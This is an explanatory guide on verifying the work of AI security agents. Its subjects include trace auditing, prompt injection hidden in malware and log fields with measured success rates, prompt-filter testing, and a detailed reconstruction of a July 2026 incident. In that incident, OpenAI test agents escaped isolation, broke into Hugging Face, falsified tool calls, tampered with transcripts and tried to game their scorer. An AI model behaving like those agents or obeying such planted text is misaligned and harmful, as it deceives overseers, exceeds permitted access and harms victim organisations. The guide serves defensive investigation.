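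A model's stated reasoning is more useful as a lead. If the model wrote that a search had failed but that it would assume there were no connections, the reviewer would know to examine that call first.

### Checking the trace itself

An audit relies on the agent's trace, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. For example, Ezell and colleagues point out that a browser agent's log may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed from one hacking incident contained small-scale falsified tool calls. That figure does not carry over to SOC agents in normal use, but the falsified calls are a good reason to keep a second record that the agent cannot change.

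The systems an agent queries often keep their own records of its calls. A SIEM may log who ran each search and when, and an identity system logs who disabled an account. A reviewer can compare these logs with the agent's trace. A call that appears only in the trace may have failed before it reached the system, or may never have happened. A query that appears only in the system's log means the trace is missing some of the agent's activity. When a call appears in both, the reviewer should check that the arguments match.

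Auditing works best if the agent has its own account, because on a shared account the reviewer cannot tell the agent's queries from an analyst's. The account should not have permission to edit or delete either set of logs. The clocks used for the two sets of logs also need to agree, or the reviewer may match a call to the wrong query.

A system's log may include the text of a search but not the rows it returned. To check the results, a reviewer has to rerun the search over the same period and compare the rows with those in the trace. Records can arrive late or expire between the two searches, so a difference does not prove that anyone falsified the trace. Logs of actions are easier to interpret. If the identity system shows that the agent's account disabled a user at 09:50 and the trace contains no such call, the team needs to find out what happened before it lets the agent act again.

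## How are suspicious prompts found and judged?

A trace can be complete and accurate and still record an investigation that an attacker steered, because the attacker may have written some of the text the agent read. Suspicious prompts turn up in three situations, and each needs a different check:

- **Evidence under analysis.** A log field, email, file or code comment may contain text addressed to the model that analyses it. The reviewer needs to know whether this text changed the verdict.
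- **Prompt records.** When an AI system is itself under investigation, its stored prompts may show that someone misused it. The reviewer needs to know what the person tried and whether it worked.
- **Leading questions.** An analyst may push a model towards a conclusion just by the way they phrase a request.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark parts of a query as data so that the database never runs them as commands. Language models have no equivalent protection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives its instructions and the evidence as a single sequence of text, and it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from that sequence.

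Developers can put labels around the evidence or train a model to prioritize its instructions. Both make prompt injection harder, but a label is just more text in the model's input. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and recommends limiting the damage instead. He passes on a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A SOC agent cannot follow this strictly, because it has to search logs that outsiders should not be able to search. But the SOC can apply the rule to actions by not letting an agent that reads outsiders' text close alerts or disable accounts.

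### Malware that addresses the analyst

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case, an unfinished piece of malware that its author called Skynet. It contained text asking any model that read it to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers tested this text on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis without following the request.

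Later attempts have been more successful. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the technique through 84 samples from four malware families, which the security firm Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code to do so. Computers skip comments when they run a script, so the comment can only be there for a reader. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

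In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. They are unreliable, but adding a comment takes almost no effort.

Other malware is designed to stop the analysis rather than change its verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and lack of memory. The text imitates the markers that analysis software puts around a sample, so a model may mistake the messages for real errors and stop the analysis. SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the text and does not report testing the messages on a model.

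ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script is a question about how to build a nuclear weapon, apparently included so that a model will refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. ESET also cites a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the model's input limit. Scanners that send a model only the start of a file are especially exposed because, according to an account Schneier quotes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, they may classify the file before reaching the malware.

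A SOC can defend against this by treating a refusal or a cut-off answer as an unfinished investigation. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese press report on the case, relays ESET's advice that missing output should trigger further checks and that no single model should decide whether code is safe. But a refusal does not prove that someone planted text, since safety filters also blocked responders' genuine requests during the Hugging Face intrusion.

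### Instructions inside log entries

An attacker can reach the model without getting a file onto a computer. Web servers record much of what a visitor sends, including the page address and browser name, so an attacker can put a message to the model in the same request as the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, and added one of four kinds of text to a field that an attacker could control. For each log, the model had to give a verdict, write a summary or recommend a response. The table shows how often the added text succeeded on 120 malicious logs when the model had no defences.

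| Added text | Verdict | Summary | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the log's formatting or of a finished verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The disguised orders never worked, which suggests that the model recognised these attacks unless something effective interfered. Plain orders had little effect, as in Check Point's test. But a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from a SOC administrator, made the model call 68 per cent of the malicious logs benign.

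Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack on a summary as successful if the model left out the intrusion, played it down or accepted the planted conclusion. They report that the imitation text never produced an explicit benign label in a summary, so software that searched for the word "benign" would miss the problem. Yet the summary they publish as an example of this attack describes the log as "classified as benign", so their count of labels may be unreliable. Either way, a reviewer should compare a summary with the log itself, because searching the summary can't reveal an intrusion it leaves out.

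The defences worked better against some attacks than others. When the researchers labelled each field and told the model that its contents were untrusted, false authority claims changed only 15 per cent of verdicts, but imitation text still corrupted 75 per cent of summaries. Adding a keyword filter cut the share of corrupted summaries to 27 per cent. When the researchers restricted the model to fixed answers without the filter, imitation text corrupted 38 per cent of summaries and false authority claims changed 33 per cent of verdicts.

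In the paper, the average success rate across all attacks and tasks fell from 26.6 per cent without defences to 11.8 per cent with the best defence. These averages include the two kinds of order, which rarely worked even without defences. For false authority and imitation text alone, the average fell from about 51 to 24 per cent. Stronger models may do better, and real logs may be harder or easier to manipulate than artificial ones.

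### Did the passage change the verdict?

Finding text addressed to a model does not show that it had any effect. A reviewer can test this in five steps:

1. Mark which parts of the agent's input came from outsiders.
2. Search those parts for text addressed to a model, including claims of authority, fake system messages and ready-made verdicts.
3. Find the point in the trace where the agent's behaviour changed, and see what it had just read.
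4. Rerun the investigation with the suspect passage removed or replaced.
5. Compare both verdicts with a manual reading of the raw record.

Suppose an alert flags a request to the login page of a web server, WEB-03, at 14:31 UTC. The agent closes the alert as benign and describes the request as routine security testing. The log entry has these fields:

| Field | Who controls it | Content |
|---|---|---|
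| Time | Server | 14:31:08 UTC |
| Response size | Server | 48 kilobytes, when this page usually sends 2 |
| Form input | Visitor | Database commands where a username should be |
| User agent | Visitor | A browser name, then a sentence presented as a note from the security team, calling the request an approved test |

Browsers identify themselves in the user agent field, so a note from the security team does not belong there. The trace shows that the AI agent had planned to search for later requests from the same address. After reading this entry, it dropped the search and closed the alert.

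For the rerun, the reviewer deletes only the sentence, leaving the browser name and everything else unchanged. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the reviewer runs each version ten times. The agent returns a benign verdict seven times with the sentence and once without it. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the sentence very probably influenced the verdict.

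An analyst who has seen neither set of verdicts then reads the original entry. The database commands and the large response suggest the attacker may have extracted data. The security team's calendar, which outsiders cannot edit, lists no test that day, so the analyst calls the activity malicious. If the calendar had listed a matching test, the agent's benign verdict would have been right, but the agent would still have based it on a sentence anyone on the internet could have written.

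The rerun is a fair comparison only if nothing else changes, so it should use the same model and prompt versions, and the saved tool results instead of new lookups. If the agent makes a query that has no saved result, the reviewer can run it separately and note the difference. During the rerun, the agent should not have tools that can change a system, because the original version contains text that may be hostile.

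If the reviewer deleted the whole form input from this entry, the evidence of the attack would be lost. Replacing a passage with a marker such as "[FILTERED]", as Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter did, could signal to the model that something was wrong and make a malicious verdict more likely. Ordinary text of about the same length is a safer replacement.

If the verdict stays the same, the passage may have had no effect, or another copy of it may remain in a different record. Both verdicts may also be wrong for some other reason, so the manual reading is still necessary.

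A reviewer still needs to do the rerun even if the agent noticed the injection. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. The models read logs and error reports in which Shah had planted commands disguised as repair advice. Each model saw each of the 32 attack texts five times, and software intercepted the commands the models tried to run.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72 per cent of runs and never tried to run the planted command exactly as written. But in 19 per cent of runs it tried other commands that Shah classed as dangerous. It tried no such commands in 50 runs on harmless texts, so the planted material probably influenced it. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried dangerous commands in 16 per cent of attack runs and 18 per cent of harmless ones. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command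 as suspicious, removed a web address from it and tried to run the rest.

### What prompt filters catch

A prompt filter is software that searches a model's input for suspicious prompts, and it could do part of the search in step 2. Shah tested four filters on the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none, so these three had miss rates of 97 to 100 per cent. Amazon's filter never examined the texts because it does not inspect tool results, and a team that switches it on may wrongly assume that it covers the agent's log queries.

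Shah reports that the filters did catch the same texts when he removed the log formatting around them. He thinks the timestamps, service names and error messages made the planted commands look like normal log content. A buyer could therefore see a filter do very well on isolated prompts and learn little about how it would perform on logs. However, Shah wrote the attack texts himself, and there were only 32 of them. With so few, Model Armor's true detection rate on such texts could be as high as about 11 per cent.

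The false-alarm rate is even less certain. ProtectAI's classifier flagged one of the ten harmless texts, which is consistent with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

As with alerts about attacks, false alarms can outnumber real detections when planted text is rare. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) cites a study of 196,682 résumés in which roughly 1 per cent contained hidden prompt injections. If 1 per cent of 10,000 documents contain planted text, a filter that catches 90 per cent of it and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and 198 false ones. Planted text could be much rarer in security logs, which would make a larger share of the flags false.

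The simplest filters look for known phrases. PromptShield removes spaces and punctuation, then searches for known orders to override a model's instructions. According to its documentation, it does not interpret intent or analyse the conversation. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. Such filters also mainly look for the plain orders that had little effect in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, and they may miss a false claim of authority if it contains no listed phrase.

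NOVA is an open-source tool for writing prompt-detection rules that can search for keywords, measure how close a passage is in meaning to a known example, or ask a language model whether the passage fits a description. Measuring similarity can catch reworded messages, but lowering the threshold to catch more usually produces more false alarms. The language model can judge meaning more flexibly, but it has to read the hostile text and may be manipulated by it.

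Nova Hunting, the project behind NOVA, publishes shared rules and links to PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts. Teams can use these to search old records for newly discovered techniques, but attackers can also check their prompts against the public rules. NOVA's developers still describe it as beta, so a team should test any rule on its own logs before relying on it.

Fetterman argues that text aimed at a model must be in plain language and is therefore always detectable. A person who reads the right passage would probably notice it, but Shah's results show that software may not. A filter helps the reviewer choose which records to read first, but even if it finds nothing, the reviewer still needs to read the outsider-controlled text behind any important benign verdict.

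### Reading the prompt records of another system

Sometimes an AI system is part of the incident. An intruder may have used a company's chat assistant to find confidential files, or investigators may recover prompts from an attacker's own computer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. The Cisco Talos newsletter *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* reports that attackers in these logs got past models' safety restrictions to develop malicious software and look for vulnerabilities.

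Investigators should collect the whole session as well as the suspicious prompt. They need the user and account, the session ID and times, the system prompt, the model's replies, any retrieved documents, and the tool calls that followed. David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack.

The retrieved documents help establish who was responsible. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the assistant then searches for payroll files. The employee's request was harmless, so the instruction to search may have come from the email. Without a copy of the email, an investigator might blame the employee.

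The security company Anvilogic summarises a method for sorting such records using "indicators of prompt compromise", patterns in prompts that may be signs of misuse. It credits the idea to the researcher Thomas Roccia. Some indicators involve manipulating the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a comment. Others involve using the model's normal functions for a harmful purpose, such as writing a persuasive message to deceive someone. A fraudster and the person who runs a company's phishing training could ask for a fake invoice email in identical words, so investigators have to look at the context of the request.

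| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Harmless question | It fits the person's work, and no suspicious action followed |
| Authorised test | Someone approved it beforehand, and the account, time and target match the approval |
| Attempt | The prompt sought a harmful result, but the model refused or the action failed |
| Success | The model supplied the harmful material, or another system's log confirms the action |

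Repeated rewording of a prompt after a refusal may indicate attempted misuse, but analysts with legitimate questions also reword them when a model refuses. A reply such as "I have disabled the account" does not prove that the account was disabled unless the identity system's log has a matching entry.

People may also describe an attempt as a test after someone discovers it. Search Engine Journal recounts how researchers hid instructions in their preprints that told AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. One researcher defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers secretly using AI. Zhicheng Lin, who examined 18 of the manuscripts, rejected this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. He reasoned that a real trap would have told the AI not to review the paper.

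Asking who would have benefited from a prompt is a useful start, but it can mislead in a SOC because a realistic security test may include text that would help an attacker, to see whether the agent follows it. An approval written before the test is therefore better evidence than the prompt's wording or a later explanation.

### Leading questions

The wording of an analyst's question can bias a model even when the evidence contains no hostile text. The question "Why is this login malicious?" assumes the conclusion, and a model may answer by collecting reasons for it. Asking "What does the log show about this login, and which explanations fit?" leaves open whether the login was malicious or benign.

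The closest measurements come from Shah's experiment, which varied the agent's standing instructions. GPT-4o tried to run the planted command in 52.5 per cent of runs when the instructions invited it to investigate and fix problems, but never when they told it to report its findings without carrying out any fixes. The same change lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 86 to 30 per cent. Shah measured actions rather than verdicts, so this is only indirect evidence about leading questions, but it shows that the operator's wording can change what a model does with the same evidence.

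The effect of an instruction is not always predictable. Telling the agents to carry out fixes directly raised the number of runs in which GPT-4o tried planted commands that would run an attacker's code, from 22 to 28 out of 30. The same instruction lowered Llama's count from 29 to 19.

An analyst can check whether a question influenced a verdict by asking a neutral version in a new session, where the model cannot see the earlier conversation. They can also ask for the best case for the opposite verdict. If the model argues equally well for both, the analyst should disregard its original conclusion and look for a record that fits only one of the two explanations. As with the rerun test, several runs of each version are better than one.

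Follow-up questions are less likely to bias the model's answer if they direct the model to a record instead of a conclusion. The analyst's questions on the university's SQL-injection ticket did this.

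## What does the Hugging Face intrusion show about analysis done largely by AI?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit known software flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated. They got out, took control of an environment that a customer was renting from another company, and used it to reach Hugging Face's production systems, where they read credentials and internal data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Willison adds that OpenAI realised the agents were its own when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that the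 company had already revoked them because of the attack.

Two teams then investigated, using AI to do most of the reading. Neither had a complete manual analysis to compare the results with, so they could only check parts of the AI's work against other records.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

A language model that triages Hugging Face's security records helped detect the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed traces of the attack, identified which credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real impact from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. It gives no timing for a manual analysis, so the comparison is presumably an estimate from experience.

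Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their providers, but the safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the same incident at OpenAI's offices, had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters.

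In both cases, the filters limited which models could do the work, regardless of their accuracy. Hugging Face advises other companies to vet a self-hosted model before an incident. The vetting should include a test on an old incident with a known answer, because a model that accepts the material may still misread it.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* quotes its summary at length. The company recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a passage in which the company considered reconstruction by hand impractical. Thousands of failed attempts had hidden the path that worked.

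According to the summary, Hugging Face recovered logs from the launchpad during its response and correlated the actions in them with its own platform logs. This was an important check, but the summary does not give the share of actions that matched. It reports that open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the attackers' encrypted material, so some of it remains unread.

The July disclosure does not describe any check of the analysis agents' output. The timeline's summary gives no error rate for the clusters and does not mention anyone reviewing a sample by hand. Staff may well have done such a review without describing it.

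The work of separating real impact from decoys particularly needs a check, because mistaking a real theft for a decoy can leave a stolen credential working. A team could take a random sample of the events its agents labelled as decoys and check the platform logs for each one to see whether anything on the server changed. Hugging Face reduced the risk differently, by doing more than its analysis required. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials it knew were affected, and began replacing others as a precaution.

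The company's account also changed between July 16 and July 27. According to the disclosure, the intruders had two ways in, and both let them run code. According to the timeline's summary, one of the two only let them read files, including credentials. The agents' transcripts support the later version. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the intruders first read files at about 04:40 UTC on July 11 and first ran code at about 16:00. Anyone who relied on the disclosure could therefore have dated the first running of code more than eleven hours too early. It is unclear whether an analysis agent made this mistake or a person simplified the account under pressure.

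Other parts of the reconstruction agree well with outside records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day and places 7,677 of them, or 44 per cent, on 11 July. Traffic on the message board that the agents used to coordinate peaked the same day, according to records from OpenAI's systems rather than Hugging Face's.

Negative findings are harder to confirm in this way. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases, but that finding covers only the machines it examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not mean nothing left the company.

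### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation at OpenAI is much better documented. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two people, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined them. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their report on 26 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, which about 1,200 agents had used without OpenAI's permission.

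Reading all of the transcripts was not feasible because many contained millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and about 65,000 hours for the whole set.

The investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents managed large groups of sub-agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and some passages from the transcripts, but the agents had chosen most of those passages.

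Wijk and colleagues call their own agents "often-unreliable" and cite METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, which found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The researchers therefore needed ways to test the agents' results without repeating the work.

### Was anything missing?

An agent can find events only in the transcripts it receives. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for each message's author.

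Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent identified the author of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six in total, so the agent had missed at least half of the authors it could have found. OpenAI also repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

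OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, an agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote each one. For six more, it found the author but not the action. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so at least one of these counts must be slightly wrong.) Some of those six came from periods missing from the transcripts, because a transcript had stopped early or the system had reset an agent's environment and wiped its recent history.

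The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only slightly over 90 per cent of it. This is consistent with their estimate, from the resets alone, that 3 to 4 per cent of the activity was lost.

The test could reveal missing transcripts because it started from a separate record. Wijk and colleagues later built a more detailed list of messages from the transcripts, and they note that this list could not have shown which transcripts were missing. A SOC can likewise test whether an agent received all the relevant logs by taking known events from another system and looking for them in the agent's input.

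Even so, the test provides little evidence about agents that never posted on the main board. Because an AI agent did the tracing, people should also confirm some of its matches. Confirming a match is much quicker than finding one, since the agent has already identified which action to check.

### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Sometimes an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking its computer's clock. The investigators' software used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times of other actions by counting the steps in between. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 120, the software would estimate 10:05 for step 110.

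The software tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the ones around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster together, so most of the trials covered parts of a transcript where times are easy to estimate.

The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. In ten of these, an agent had seen the time, and the software's times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the software's estimates were right to within a few minutes.

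Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect an hourly chart of activity, but they can change who appears to have discovered something first. Larger errors can produce plainly wrong results. One attempt to tamper with a transcript seemed to have happened before the message board existed, though the investigators found no sign that agents had developed such methods so early. They think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event was not tampering.

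### How reliable were the classifiers?

The investigators searched the full dataset twelve times, each time for one kind of agent behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up the results.

| Behaviour | What the sweeps found | Known problem |
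|---|---|---|
| Falsifying tool calls | 96 transcripts | An earlier sweep for deception missed this behaviour, and the later one still missed several known cases |
| Considering whether to alert a person | 10 examples | Only 3 to 6 were real |
| Interest in tampering with transcripts | At least 20% of agents | Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50% |

The jump from 20 to around 50 per cent shows how much a classifier's result can depend on its instructions. Each figure may be right under its own definition of "interest in tampering".

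A person can check the ten examples of agents considering whether to alert someone by reading them, but confirming that there were no others would mean reading everything the classifier did not flag. The finding that agents very rarely considered alerting anyone therefore depends on how many cases the classifier missed, which the investigators do not report. They also do not report an error rate for the sweep that produced their best-known figure, the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack.

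They were careful in other places. When a classifier could not reliably separate tampering with transcripts from tampering with the test's scorer (the program that graded the agents' work), they combined the two categories in their charts. The AI produced analysis faster than three people could review it, and they state which results they had little time to read, including those of the sweeps for large joint projects and team structures.

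The file recovery was easier to verify. Agents had posted files on the board in thousands of pieces, and the investigators used software to reassemble them. The software identified 5,855 files and recovered 4,489 of them in a valid format. Software can usually detect a badly reassembled archive because it won't open, but this kind of check doesn't work for a misleading summary.

### Errors in the agents' reports

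The investigators overlooked some of their agents' errors for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

One analysis agent's summary was misleading in a less obvious way, because it did not make clear that the act it summarised was malicious and deceptive. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless.

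The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first summary may have made the act sound too worrying. Other agents on the message board had approved the change, it said, and as far as the attacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too. Wijk and colleagues did not see either analysis agent state an outright falsehood, but they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

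Every claim in such a summary could be accurate, so a reviewer also has to ask whether someone at the victim's company would describe the event the same way.

The choice of model added another risk, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was analysing them. The investigators saw no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 avoided this conflict but did not guarantee accuracy.

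Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. They used AI anyway because three people could not have covered so much material in the time they had, and it let them understand the incident far faster. Better prompts improved the results somewhat, but the investigators remain less confident in their conclusions than they would be about an incident simple enough to investigate by hand.

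More transcripts also changed how they understood "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages. They first took it to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, then learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Earlier summaries could have quoted the messages accurately and still been wrong about who was organising the work.

### Two accounts of motive

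Hugging Face and the investigators from METR and Redwood agree that the agents were trying to cheat on their test, but disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, "as far as we were able to infer". This was a reasonable reading of Hugging Face's logs, since the only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, an analysis of more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories, reaches the same conclusion about their apparent goal.

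Wijk and colleagues think that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. They had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals and label the reasons those agents gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
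| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so these counts do not show which one mattered most. When the analysis agent had to pick a main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want to see earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them.

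Better evidence is that the agents had little reason to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They held back from submitting these answers because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check. Many agents also believed that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no valid solution to steal.

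Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own systems. If an agent opens a dataset of past attempts, the server's log will be the same whether it wants the solutions or clues about the scorer. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the company's first account as "the victim's view". The records available to each team support different kinds of conclusion:

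| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Launchpad and platform logs (Hugging Face) | Which commands ran and what data the intruders reached | Why they wanted it |
| Files in public repositories (HiddenLayer) | Tools and material that the agents prepared | Whether and how the agents used each one |
| Message board (Wijk and colleagues) | How agents shared findings and divided the work | Plans they did not post |
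| Transcripts (Wijk and colleagues) | The reasons agents gave as they worked | Reasons they did not state, and activity missing from the record |

The transcripts are the best evidence of motive among these sources, although an agent's stated reasoning is not always the real reason for its actions. The logs are better evidence of what happened on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some of the technical details, and did not try to establish how far the compromise went.

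The published accounts are also not fully independent of each other. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the assessment by METR and Redwood informed its own analysis. OpenAI also supplied METR and Redwood with their data and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. If the two reports agree on a point, both may be relying on the same transcripts.

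Responders to an intrusion can search in the wrong place if they misjudge the attackers' motive. Responders who assume that the attackers wanted solutions will look first at which datasets the attackers opened. If the attackers wanted to understand the scorer, source code and internal services matter just as much, because some of these agents thought that part of the scorer might run on Hugging Face's systems. Until records from the attacker's side are available, responders can treat both motives as possible and look for the actions each would have led to.

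## How are software vulnerabilities reported by AI confirmed?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. It stays in the program until someone fixes it, so a reviewer can test many AI reports of vulnerabilities by running the program. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the flaw. Most claims about a past attack cannot be tested this way, because the attack happened once and investigators have only the records it left.

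### Reproducing a flaw

Suppose an agent reports that version 3.2 of a photo library writes outside its allotted memory when it opens an image with a false width. According to the agent, anyone could take over a website by uploading such an image.

The reviewer first confirms that version 3.2 exists and contains the function named in the report. If the report cites a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, the reviewer also looks it up. Some respondents to a survey by the security company Pentest-Tools had received AI-generated CVEs that did not exist, according to ITPro's *Pentesters are finding more bugs with AI than they can fix*.

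The reviewer then checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw. The website may never call the faulty function, or it may reject images with impossible dimensions before the library opens them. This check usually requires someone who knows the software. SRLabs, a security consultancy, reports that almost all AI output in audits needs expert review for reachability, context and impact.

Researchers can confirm a vulnerability directly by testing it on a real application. The security firm Wiz used AI models to find a vulnerability in PHP, the language behind many websites. According to a timeline that Willison quotes, Wiz found it on 19 August 2026 and confirmed the next day that someone without an account could use it to run code on Drupal, a program for building websites. Wiz confirmed the same for WordPress on 21 August and reported its findings to PHP's security team on 24 August.

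To reproduce the photo library's flaw, the reviewer builds version 3.2 from the official source code on an isolated machine that holds no real data, since the proof of concept may be malicious. The reviewer then opens the image and checks why the program stopped, because an exit with an error may only mean that the program rejected a bad file. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) handles this problem in a collection of 112 real bugs by using scripts that report a crash only if it is the one associated with the vulnerability.

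Some flaws appear only when two operations overlap. For this reason, Le and colleagues run each proof of concept ten times before they accept that a patch has stopped the crash. Even so, a flaw that appears in one run in ten has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in any of the ten. A few clean runs are therefore weak evidence against a report of such a flaw.

If a fixed version of the library exists, the reviewer opens the same image in that version. If only version 3.2 crashes, that links the crash to the reported flaw. If both versions crash, that suggests that the crash has a different cause or that the fix is incomplete. For a new flaw, the reviewer can write a temporary fix at the suspected cause and check whether the crash stops.

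Flaws that do not cause a crash must be detected by something other than a crash. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm's engineers had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compare cryptographic libraries that implement the same standards. If two libraries treat the same certificate differently, at least one may be wrong, but a person still has to decide which.

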